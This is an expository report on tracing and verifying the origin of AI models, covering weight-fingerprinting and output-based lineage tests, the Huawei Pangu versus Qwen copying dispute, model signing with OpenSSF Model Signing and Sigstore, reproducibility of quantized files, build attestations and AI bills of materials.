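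modelDNA always reads the same weight positions in two models of the same shape. If it chose new positions each time, it might compare weight 5 of one model with weight 900 of the other, and even identical models would look unrelated. For GGUF files, it first converts the compressed weights back to ordinary numbers and reverses a reordering that the file converter applies to some Llama-type models.

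Each fingerprint contains four kinds of evidence.

| Signal | What modelDNA compares | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Spread curves | The standard deviation of the weights, layer by layer | Survives continued training |
| Small vectors | Normalisation and bias values | Survives heavy training |
| Sampled weights | The cosine at the fixed positions | Quickly identifies ordinary fine-tunes |
| Spectra | The largest singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its input | Unaffected by reordering or rotation |

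A logistic model then combines the average scores s₁ to s₄ into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄)))

Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the constants on artificial model families. They don't allow negative values for w₁ to w₄, so greater similarity can never lower the probability. When modelDNA can't compute a signal, it fills in that signal's average for unrelated models. They describe this as neutral, but it is a cautious choice because it makes a true link look weaker.

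modelDNA reports a match only if the probability is at least 0.90, and treats anything from 0.50 to 0.90 as inconclusive. It flags a package's declared parent as inconsistent only when the weights strongly contradict it. An empty parent field never triggers the warning.

### Results on LineageBench

To test the tool, Bin Adil and Aamir assembled LineageBench, a set of 15 models whose parentage the publishers had documented in technical reports, release notes or model cards. They did not rely on the `base_model` field because the tool is meant to check it. The main results cover 13 true parent-child pairs and 107 unrelated pairs.

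modelDNA ranked the right parent first for all 13 models and produced no false positives. The lowest probability for a true pair was 0.943 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.660. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no result fell in the inconclusive range, but 0.660 does.

These results are good, but the benchmark is small. With no errors in 107 unrelated pairs, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.8% at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, the tool could miss up to about 21% of true links. Both estimates are even less certain because many pairs share a model. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% per comparison would matter. If errors were independent, comparing each unrelated model with all 37 bases would wrongly link about 3.6% of these models to a base.

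The main results also leave out two harder cases. One is SOLAR-10.7B, built by stacking layers from Mistral-7B. modelDNA returned "no match" because the two models have different numbers of layers. Bin Adil and Aamir count this as abstaining, but a user could easily take it as evidence that SOLAR is independent. MDIR, by contrast, correctly found that SOLAR consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. The other is a model quantized in a format that modelDNA can't fully read, though it still ranked the right parent first.

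The tool can find the right parent model but misidentify how the two models are related. It labelled `Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b`, a fine-tune of Llama 2, as a quantized copy because the training had changed the weights so little. The tool's exact probabilities are also less trustworthy than its rankings, since 13 real examples are too few to check the probabilities.

### Recovering a merge recipe

Most merging methods compute each new weight as roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights. Since modelDNA reads the same positions in every model, the merged model's sample is the same average of the parents' samples. The tool can therefore estimate the proportions by constrained least squares. It looks for the shares α₁, α₂ and so on that minimise

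|y − (α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …)|², subject to α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

where *y* is the merged model's sample and each *x* is a possible parent's.

Take parents A = (1, 0, 2) and B = (3, 4, 0) and a child (1.5, 1, 1.5). Because the shares add up to 1, only B's share has to be calculated. Subtracting A from the child gives (0.5, 1, −0.5), and subtracting A from B gives (2, 4, −2). B's share is then

(0.5 × 2 + 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 2) / (2² + 4² + 2²) = 6/24 = 0.25

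A's share is 0.75, and the mixture reproduces the child exactly. If someone then fine-tuned the child to (1.6, 1, 1.5), the same calculation would give B a share of about 0.26 and leave a small error.

The constraint matters more in practice than here. Parents of a real merge are usually fine-tunes of the same base, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more, so ordinary least squares can hardly distinguish them. Subtracting one model from the others removes what they share and leaves mainly the changes from fine-tuning, which tend to differ a lot between training runs.

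Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on merges with published recipes. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For NeuralPipe-7B, whose recipe varies by layer, the recovered shares for the attention layers correlated with the published ones at 0.999.

modelDNA still labelled Monarch "ambiguous". It calls a model a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error that the best single parent leaves, and for Monarch the figure was 22%. A lower threshold would cause false alarms, because an ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25% when an irrelevant second parent happens to improve the fit.

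The user also has to include the actual parents among the candidates, or the shares won't describe the recipe. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch, and the tool gave Monarch a share of 1.000 when it was on the list. When the list had only earlier ancestors, the tool gave 0.44 to a grandparent.

### Rebuilding a family tree

In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) try to reconstruct whole model families when no links are known. Their method, MoTHer, first groups models by the distance between their weights. In a test family of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of steps between two models in the tree. For models made with adapters, MoTHer instead uses the rank of the difference between weight matrices, because an adapter makes changes of limited rank.

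Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent. For that, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of weights contains:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

where μ is the average weight. In the researchers' experiments, kurtosis rose almost steadily during broad, general training and fell during fine-tuning for a particular task. Between a base and its fine-tune, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent. MoTHer combines distance and direction into a cost for each possible link, then finds the tree with the lowest total cost.

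The researchers tested it on sets of 105 image models from five families. A link counted as correct only if both the parent and the direction were right.

| How the models were made | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Adapters of different ranks | 100% |
| Adapters of the same rank | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | 94% |
| A mix of adapters and full fine-tuning | 83% |

The paper's text gives 90% accuracy for the mixed set, the same as for each family on its own. Accuracy fell to 79% in a separate tree with five generations.

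To infer direction, MoTHer needs to know whether each model came from general training or fine-tuning. Horwitz and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable because people generally know which models are foundation models. But if someone gets the training stage wrong, the same difference in kurtosis implies the opposite direction. For five versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, they judged the later versions to be more general and reversed the rule for inferring direction from kurtosis. MoTHer then recovered three of the four links. That judgement relied on knowledge about the models that may be unavailable for an obscure upload.

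The method also needs the number of families in advance and assumes one parent per model, so it can't fully handle merges. It ran in seconds to minutes on an ordinary processor, but three million models would require about 4.5 trillion pairwise comparisons.

### Tests that use only a model's answers

Outsiders usually can't see the weights of a model offered only through an online service, so they have to rely on its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send random prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent and count how often both give the same next token. They also count how often the suspect agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. They report a link only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

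Suppose a suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 330. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. With 200 prompts and the same percentages, it would occur by chance about 7% of the time, which is too often to report a link.

The researchers tested more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the reported links were correct, and the test found 80–90% of the true links. When they chose prompts on which models tend to disagree, they needed only about 500.

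For the smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of true links found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of reported links that were correct from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, the test also picks up slight similarities that come from similar training rather than descent. The choice of controls matters even more than the number of prompts. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the links reported for the smaller models were correct.

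Developers who want to know whether someone has copied their model have more information to use. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that uses the original model's next-token scores but only ordinary text from the suspect model. It assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to evade the test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact statistical tests, but these require the original's training data and either a lot of text from the suspect or retraining several models.

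Other tests of weights also have very high reported accuracy. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) made no errors on 60 related and 90 unrelated model pairs, and MDIR made none on LeaFBench, an independent collection of model comparisons. The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| modelDNA (Bin Adil and Aamir) | Parts of the weights | About 2 minutes, no graphics processor | None in 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs |
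| Exact test (Zhu and colleagues) | All weights, same architecture | Some versions also run the models | No missed links in 69 related pairs |
| MDIR (Zhang and Goldstein) | Weights, starting with the embedding tables | One pair of matrices at a time | None on LeaFBench |
| AWM (Zeng et al.) | Weight matrices | Under 30 seconds on one graphics processor | None in 150 pairs |
| MoTHer (Horwitz and colleagues) | All weights and the training stage | Seconds to minutes for the test sets | 0–17% of links wrong in the main sets |
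| Next-token test (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers from the suspect, possible parents and controls | About 500 to 3,000 prompts per model | 5–10% of reported links wrong, 10–20% of true links missed |

The researchers used different models and definitions of an error, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. But they suggest that access to the weights helps a great deal.

### Does similarity show descent?

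An accusation of copying rests on four claims: that two models are too similar for coincidence, that they therefore share a starting point, that this starting point was the named parent, and that the accused model came later. A similarity test can support the first claim, but the others usually need other evidence.

A match between individual weights is hard to explain by coincidence. Similar outputs are weaker evidence that two models are related, because unrelated models often give similar answers, as Zhang and Goldstein point out. Related models can also give quite different outputs. In Zhu and colleagues' data, CodeLlama's outputs differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the outputs of two independently trained models differed from Llama 2's.

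Two models can also share a starting point without either descending from the other. If their developers used the same architecture, initialization method and random seed, both may have begun with the same random weights. This seems unlikely for companies working separately but is plausible within one laboratory. Zhang and Goldstein count such models as related, so a positive MDIR result doesn't prove that anyone reused trained weights.

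Shared ancestors are a more common problem. Two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B resemble each other, so if a database contains only one of them, that one could look like the other's parent. Even with the right candidates, the evidence may not distinguish them. A fine-tune can match both version 0.1 and version 0.3 of Mistral-7B, and modelDNA reports a tie when their probabilities are within 0.03 of each other. MDIR can't determine which of two related models is closer to a third.

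If the weights show a direct link between two models, investigators still have to establish which was derived from the other. Kurtosis may help, but a release date or a dated copy of the files is easier to interpret. These dates can still mislead if a company trained its model long before publishing it.

The absence of a match doesn't prove that two models are independent either. A distilled model can start with its own random weights, so its weights may show no link to the model it was distilled from. Zhu and colleagues treat such models as independent. An output test might detect the resemblance, but it would not easily distinguish distillation from fine-tuning.

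People can also disguise a copy by rearranging its weights without changing what the model does, which defeats tests that compare weights position by position. modelDNA's spectra are meant to survive some of these changes, so a low score for sampled weights combined with a high score for spectra is suspicious. A separate test by Zhu and colleagues first aligns the two models' hidden units. It still detected a Llama 2 fine-tune after they retrained any one of its 32 feed-forward blocks from scratch. The test has no guaranteed false-positive rate, although it behaved as expected on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

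Crude damage to the weights is less effective at hiding a model's origin. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the weights to the embedding table of Llama-3.2-3B, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 54.1% to 26.0%, about chance level, but MDIR still detected the link to the original model. More careful attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had considered robust, so a negative result from any of these tests doesn't rule out copying by someone determined to hide it.

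### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu has 72 billion parameters, about five times as many as the Qwen model. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argues that Huawei used upcycling, in which developers copy a smaller model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts network and continue training.

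Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of four types of attention matrix in each layer and measured how closely the resulting spread curves matched between models. modelDNA later adopted the same kind of evidence. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9. The curves also stayed similar in known cases of descent, including a Qwen model that Alibaba made by upcycling.

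Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips.

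Critics also accused Huawei of repackaging Qwen's code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reports. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei's AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025) says Huawei replied that using open-source code was "common practice" and that it had followed the licences. Shared code could explain similarities in design, but it would not normally make individual trained weights match.

The dispute therefore depends on whether spread curves can distinguish shared weights from a shared design. Yoon and colleagues write that the curves partly reflect a model's architecture. Two companies with similar designs and training methods might get similar curves, and a comparison of twelve models can't show how often that happens. The broader evidence is mixed. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison on LeaFBench, the same method was 99.6% accurate, but *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that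 coarse statistics of this kind fail in many comparisons.

A correlation of 0.927 was a good reason to investigate but didn't prove copying. In a February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among models of "unclear origin". Huawei had published Pangu's weights, so outsiders could in principle repeat the calculation or run a more detailed test, contrary to Bin Adil and Aamir's claim that no neutral party could rerun the calculation. Early checkpoints from Huawei would also help, because they could show whether training began with random weights.

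Yoon and colleagues went well beyond their evidence when they accused Huawei of fabricating parts of its technical report and wrote that core contributors probably knew of the misconduct. Similar weights can't show what those people knew. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remains.

### When a false accusation is worse than a missed link

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a lineage tool can make. A missed link often changes nothing, and someone may find it later with a better test. A false accusation can immediately damage a developer's reputation, and the developer may struggle to disprove it without releasing private training records. Nikolić and colleagues add that a company might take legal action or retrain a model because of a wrong result.

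As with guessed metadata fields, the right threshold for reporting a link depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a missed link, reporting a link is worthwhile only when its probability is above 9/(9 + 1), or 0.90, which is also modelDNA's threshold. This calculation works only if the probabilities are reliable, and modelDNA's are still largely untested on real models.

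In a security recall, missing a link can be worse than raising a false alarm. If a parent model contains a backdoor, a missed child may stay in use, while a false alarm may only take a model's owner an afternoon to check. If missing a link is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the probability threshold for flagging a link falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. A hub could then privately ask the owners of many possible descendants to inspect their models, without publicly accusing anyone of copying.

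## What a signature on a model proves

Weight comparisons can only estimate a model's origin after the fact. Publishers can provide better evidence by signing a model when they release it. A digital signature is a short code that the signer computes from data with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the data has changed.

### From a hash to a signature

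Suppose a package called `acme/ticket-sorter` has three files. Before release, Acme computes the SHA-256 hash of each file, puts the names and hashes in a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. An attacker then replaces the tokenizer somewhere between Acme and a user.

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the user's copy |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | `4e1a…` | `4e1a…` |
| `tokenizer.json` | `b07c…` | `93d5…` |
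| `model.safetensors` | `2f88…` | `2f88…` |

The user's software checks the manifest's signature, which is still valid, and then hashes the downloaded files. One hash doesn't match the manifest, so verification fails.

The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then Acme's signature would no longer match the manifest. The attacker could also sign the altered manifest with a different key. That signature would be valid, and users would discover the fraud only if they checked whether it came from Acme.

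Signing the whole list is safer than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the current weights with a tokenizer that Acme signed a year ago, and every file would pass verification. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signed manifest partly to avoid such mismatches. For very large models, it suggests hashing portions of each file in parallel.

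### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for this called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signature goes in a separate file, so publishers don't have to change the model or its format. That file has three layers:

- The statement lists the path and hash of every file in the model.
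- The envelope holds the statement together with the signature over it.
- The bundle adds what a user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

The statement can also hold other fields, which the free signing tool's developers plan to use for model card information, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

Publishers can sign with a private key that they keep for years, but anyone who steals the key can sign in their name. The alternative is Sigstore, a free signing service. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to that account. The certificate expires soon after the publisher signs the model, so the publisher has no long-lived key to protect.

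Someone who takes over an account can still sign as its owner. Sigstore records each signature in a public log whose entries can't be removed. The log doesn't prevent false signatures, but a publisher who monitors it can spot signatures it didn't make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue employee who releases a model in the company's name. If nobody monitors the log, such a signature can go unnoticed.

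To verify a model signed this way, users have to enter the identity they expect and the login service that confirms it. The tool has no default because it has no way to determine who should have signed. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to expect a signature from `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, confirmed by IBM's login service. IBM still calls the feature experimental, and its instructions are inconsistent about the tool's version, giving 1.0.1 in the text and 1.1.1 in the installation command.

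### What "verification succeeded" means

Users may infer more from a valid signature than it supports. They might have any of four claims in mind, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The files are unchanged since signing | Matching hashes | The signed manifest |
| This party signed them | A valid signature from the expected identity | The security of the signer's key or account |
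| This process produced them | A signed record of the build | Whoever, or whatever, made the record |
| The description is true | Tests of the model and its data | Whoever ran the tests |

An OMS signature supports the first two claims but not the last. For example, Nvidia's speech model Parakeet had the wrong class in its configuration file. If Nvidia had signed that package, the manifest would have included the hash of the incorrect file, and verification would have succeeded for every user. A user who corrected the class would then have seen verification fail. Only Nvidia could have fixed this properly, by correcting the file and signing the package again.

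The same applies to a false parent or accuracy figure in a signed model card. Sigstore's stated aim is to let users check claims about a model's integrity and provenance without having to trust the trainer. Users can check the file hashes themselves, but this doesn't verify the model's training history.

CoSAI also wants publishers to sign claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a benchmark. The signature only shows that the publisher stated the score, so CoSAI goes too far when it writes that such a claim can assure users that the score is above some threshold. It acknowledges elsewhere that signing doesn't guarantee performance, and its main argument is that signing makes publishers accountable. They can't easily deny a claim they have signed, and users who find that it was false can stop trusting them.

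### Signed originals and quantized copies

A signature often covers a different file from the one people run. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that developers sign full-precision weights, while people who run models on their own computers typically use a quantized copy, usually made by someone other than the developer. The person who made the copy could sign it too, but a dishonest one could also sign a copy with a backdoor. To confirm that a copy is faithful, somebody has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same file.

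Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has achieved exact reproduction for more than 96% of its software packages. Liu and Tsai checked whether the 200 most downloaded GGUF packages on Hugging Face in August 2026 could also be reproduced exactly. Two had no weight file. For 148 of the other 198, outsiders could obtain the source weights and any calibration data. None recorded the full build environment, including the compiler and its arithmetic settings, so none met the researchers' standard for exact reproduction.

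The zero is partly due to the file format. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so only the model card could have recorded it. Only 19 cards gave even the llama.cpp release used to make the file. A file may still be reproducible without these records, because a verifier can try likely environments until the hashes match.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four packages whose cards disclosed the other inputs. Using only the cards, they could not reproduce any of the files compressed at the common Q4_K_M level. One cause was a compiler setting that merges a multiplication and an addition into one step, so the computer rounds once instead of twice. This tiny difference can change the scale that the quantizer chooses for a block of weights. Some cards also left out how strongly the publisher had compressed each array. Once they supplied both details, 7 of 8 files matched exactly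 on x86 processors and 5 of 8 on Arm processors.

Publishers could therefore make many of these files verifiable with little loss of quality. One compiler setting gave identical output on all the machines tested, and it worsened perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text, by only 0.06%. Publishers would have to turn on this setting, which isn't the default in llama.cpp, and share the importance matrix, because the researchers got a different result when they tried to recompute one.

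Repeating a whole quantization takes time, so Liu and Tsai also consider checking a random sample. If an attacker had altered 10 of a file's 10,000 pieces, a verifier would have to recompute about 2,600 pieces for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered piece.

If an exact match isn't possible, tampering is hard to distinguish from rounding. In the researchers' tests, random changes to as much as 0.2% of the weights could pass for normal variation. That would be 54 million weights in a 27-billion-parameter model. A targeted edit to the embedding table also escaped detection. Even an exact match only shows that the quantization was honest, so a faithful copy of malicious weights would still pass.

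### Recording how a model was built

A build attestation is a signed statement of how a file was made. Many software developers use a framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its records contain the build service's identity, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of everything that went into the build, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

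For a fine-tuned model, such a record could list the commit of the training script and the hashes of the base model and dataset. The base model's hash would identify the exact parent, which `base_model` doesn't, and the commit would provide the link to training code that AraBERT's weights lack. Sigstore's developers have a separate project that generates SLSA records for models built on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud.

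Users of these records have to trust the build service, which is usually more reliable than a developer's memory. A dataset's hash identifies the data but doesn't show whether it was clean or lawfully obtained.

The record also stops when the build ends. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that neither SLSA nor Sigstore's log shows which registry distributed a file, and that the same signed file has identical signatures when uploaded to two registries. Users can therefore verify a copy from any registry, but an investigator can't use the signature to tell which registry supplied a bad one.

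Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, try to reduce the need to trust the company whose computers do the training. All three work at Intel Labs, and their prototype uses a security feature of Intel's processors. It works as follows:

1. Software on the training system hashes every dataset, model and program that a job uses.
2. The job runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the computer that the operator can't easily read or alter. The processor can sign a statement of which software is running there.
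3. When the job ends, the software signs a record of the inputs, operations and outputs with a key generated inside that environment.
4. Each new record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data.
5. A log stores the records in a way that makes later changes detectable.

Users still have to trust the hardware, the operator of the log and whoever verifies the records. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the machines and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Atlas therefore seems better suited to checking a cloud company than a developer who trains on their own machines and could tamper with them.

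In preliminary tests, Atlas increased training time by less than 8%. The tests covered two fairly small fine-tuning projects, one with the language model BERT and one with a model that ranks search results. The paper doesn't give detailed timings, and it argues that Atlas is secure without testing it against real attacks.

The same 8% overhead would add about 138,000 processor-hours to the 1.72 million used to train Llama-2-70B. But developers train models of that size on graphics processors, and Spoczynski and colleagues say support for attesting this hardware is still limited. They cite earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 in protected environments with less than 10% overhead, so the overhead may be manageable once the hardware supports attestation.

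Hardware can also support some claims about what a model does. Spoczynski and colleagues mention Laminator, a system that uses trusted hardware to produce verifiable statements of a model's properties. If the hardware ran an accuracy test and signed the score, users wouldn't have to trust the publisher to report it correctly, but they would still have to judge whether the test was good.

### Who signs models today

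Nvidia has signed every model it publishes on its NGC hub since March 2025 and gives these models a "Signed" badge, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, where the signature shows that Nvidia published the files, not that Meta made them. Nvidia signs models just before publication, so its signature wouldn't reveal a change made between training and signing. CoSAI recommends also signing at the end of training, because an insider could alter the model before release.

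OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype that signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and then displays the result. Because uploaders do no extra work, this could raise adoption a great deal, but OpenSSF doesn't report how many models the trial covered.

OpenSSF writes that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account, but this is true only if they know which account belongs to Meta. The hub would sign an impostor's uploads in the same way. It would also keep signing for anyone who took over an abandoned account name.

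CoSAI describes three levels of maturity in its paper, which its governing board approved in September 2025.

| Level | What an organisation signs |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model's files |
| 2 | The files and their links to parent models and other dependencies |
| 3 | Detailed records of how the model was built and what properties it has, which software can check against the organisation's rules |

The signatures that Nvidia describes are at level 1. CoSAI doesn't report how many organisations have reached each level.

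Hugging Face's own signing feature is still the optional one that Jiang and colleagues described in their 2022 study of hubs. It exists because Git lets anyone put any name on a commit. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* demonstrates this with Elon Musk's name. Developers can create a key with the program GPG, upload the public half to their account and sign their commits. The hub labels a commit "Verified" if the signature matches and "Unverified" if it can't confirm the signature.

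Very few developers have signed their commits. In their interview study, Jiang and colleagues found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 packages (0.21%), and only two verified organisations had any. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted about 1,240 signed commits among 2.02 million in 2023, or roughly 1 in 1,600. Hugging Face could verify only 296 of them. The other signatures don't necessarily indicate tampering, since some uploaders may not have registered their keys. The researchers couldn't determine why they were unverified because Hugging Face doesn't publish users' public keys.

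Maven Central, a registry of Java packages, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one in 2023. The requirement gets people to sign, but only 72.9% of those signatures were valid. Nearly all the failures came from problems with public keys, such as keys that had expired or that the researchers couldn't find. Sigstore's short-lived certificates avoid much of this key trouble.

| | Signed commit on Hugging Face | OMS signature |
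|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One commit and its history | The files in the manifest |
| Who the signer is | The owner of a key registered with the hub | The owner of a key, certificate or login account |
| Who can check it | Mainly the hub | Anyone who knows which signer to expect |
| After someone copies the files to another hub | Lost, unless the Git history is copied too | Still valid if the signature file is copied too |

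An OMS signature is an ordinary file, so a publisher can add one to a Hugging Face package. Users then have to check the signature themselves.

### If the hub itself is compromised

After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps, and reported that its own software packages were clean (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings have limits, because an intruder may have been able to change files even if no changes reached users.

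Users who want to check a model without trusting the hub need evidence from another source. If they saved a file's SHA-256 hash before the intrusion, they can hash the file again and compare the results. A pinned commit is weaker protection because it only specifies which files to send, and a compromised hub could send different ones. The user's software would also have to check the contents. Jiang and colleagues warned in 2022 that a rogue employee could alter models on a hub's servers because many open hubs did not properly check that downloaded files matched the uploaded ones.

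The "Verified" label on a commit wouldn't help against an attacker who controlled the hub, because the hub displays the label and keeps the public keys. An OMS signature is more useful if the proof of the signer's identity comes from outside the hub, as it does for IBM's Granite models. Nvidia's instructions tell users to download its certificate from NGC, which also supplies the model and the signature, so an attacker who controlled NGC might replace all three, though users who had saved the certificate earlier would notice. In Kaggle's design, the hub confirms the uploader's identity, so an attacker who controlled the hub might be able to sign models under other people's names, although the false signatures would appear in the public log.

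Signing protects users from a hub that alters a model only if they check every signature and refuse unsigned packages. CoSAI writes that signing means this risk "is completely eliminated", but if users accept unsigned packages, an attacker could delete the signature, and few people would be suspicious on a hub where hardly anyone signs. An attacker could also offer an older release with a known flaw, whose signature would still be valid, so users need to know which version to expect.

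Few companies are likely to check model signatures carefully by hand. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers have begun to sign models, but that enforcing signature checks when servers download the models is still manual. It describes an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, that verifies a model's OMS signature before the program using it starts. The add-on checks only programs that administrators have labelled for it.

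## Bills of materials for models

When a hub flags a model, a company needs to know quickly which of its products contain that model or something derived from it. This requires an inventory that software can search, because checking a signature covers only the files that somebody is already looking at. For ordinary programs, the inventory is a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components and their origins. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models, datasets and training settings.

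### What an entry looks like

The two widely used formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, according to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and 17 partner organisations. In CycloneDX, a shortened entry for the invented model `acme/ticket-sorter` might look like this:

```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.5",
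  "version": 1,
  "components": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "ticket-sorter",
    "purl": "pkg:huggingface/acme/ticket-sorter@1f0c…",
    "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "2f88…"}],
    "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
    "pedigree": {"ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "small-text-model",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example/small-text-model@77d2…"
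    }]}
  }]
}
```

The `purl`, or package URL, gives the hub, the package and the commit, and the hash identifies the exact weight file. Under `pedigree`, Acme lists the parent model and its commit. Hugging Face's `base_model` field doesn't include the commit. The file would still be valid if Acme had named the wrong parent or omitted the pedigree.

Datasets can have entries too. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, compare how the two formats describe them.

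| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of entry | Component of type `data` | `File` or `Package` |
| File hash | `hashes` | `checksums` |
| Licence | `licenses` | `licenseConcluded` |

They object that neither format shows what a dataset was used for, such as training or testing, or links it to the weights it helped produce. But they are promoting their own format and may be too harsh on SPDX. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIBoMGen* that SPDX 3.0 has fields specific to AI.

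### Copying a card or recording a run

Two AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) can have the same fields filled in but rest on very different evidence. Some generators, such as ALOHA for Hugging Face models, read a package after publication and copy what they find. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that ALOHA can't detect a swapped model or a processing step that the uploader didn't report. A training system can instead write the record as it runs, from the files it loads.

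| Information | Copied from the card | Recorded during training |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model | A name the uploader entered | Hash of the file that training started from |
| Training data | A dataset's name | Hash of the data used |
| Training settings | What the uploader reported | Values the software used |
| Licence and intended use | What the uploader entered | What the developer entered |

Recording doesn't improve the last row, because no training run can reveal which licence the owner chose.

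### What 97,940 inventories contained

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much information a copying tool can find. They collected records of 2,942,466 public Hugging Face models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, because generating an AIBOM for every model would have taken too long. About 84% of the models they kept generate text, so the results mostly describe language models.

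They used a free generator from OWASP, an organisation that works on software security. It takes a package's name, reads the model card, configuration and other public information, and writes a CycloneDX file. It then scores the file out of 100. Each of five categories earns points in proportion to how many of its fields are present:

points = weight × (fields present / fields in the category)

| Category | Weight | Average share present | Average points |
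|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |

The generator deducts 10% from the total if two or three critical fields are missing, 20% if four or more are, and another 5% if at least five "important" fields are missing. The average points add up to 57.0 before deductions, and the average final score was 54.3, so most packages seem to have lost the 5%.

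The average AIBOM's score of 54 overstates how complete it is, because the scale practically starts at 46.6. The generator itself fills in required fields such as the format's name and a serial number. The lowest results in each category add up to 49.1 points, or 46.6 after the 5% deduction, which was also the lowest score in the study. The highest was 68.7, so uploaders' documentation changed the score by about 22 points at most.

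| Field | AIBOMs that contained it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
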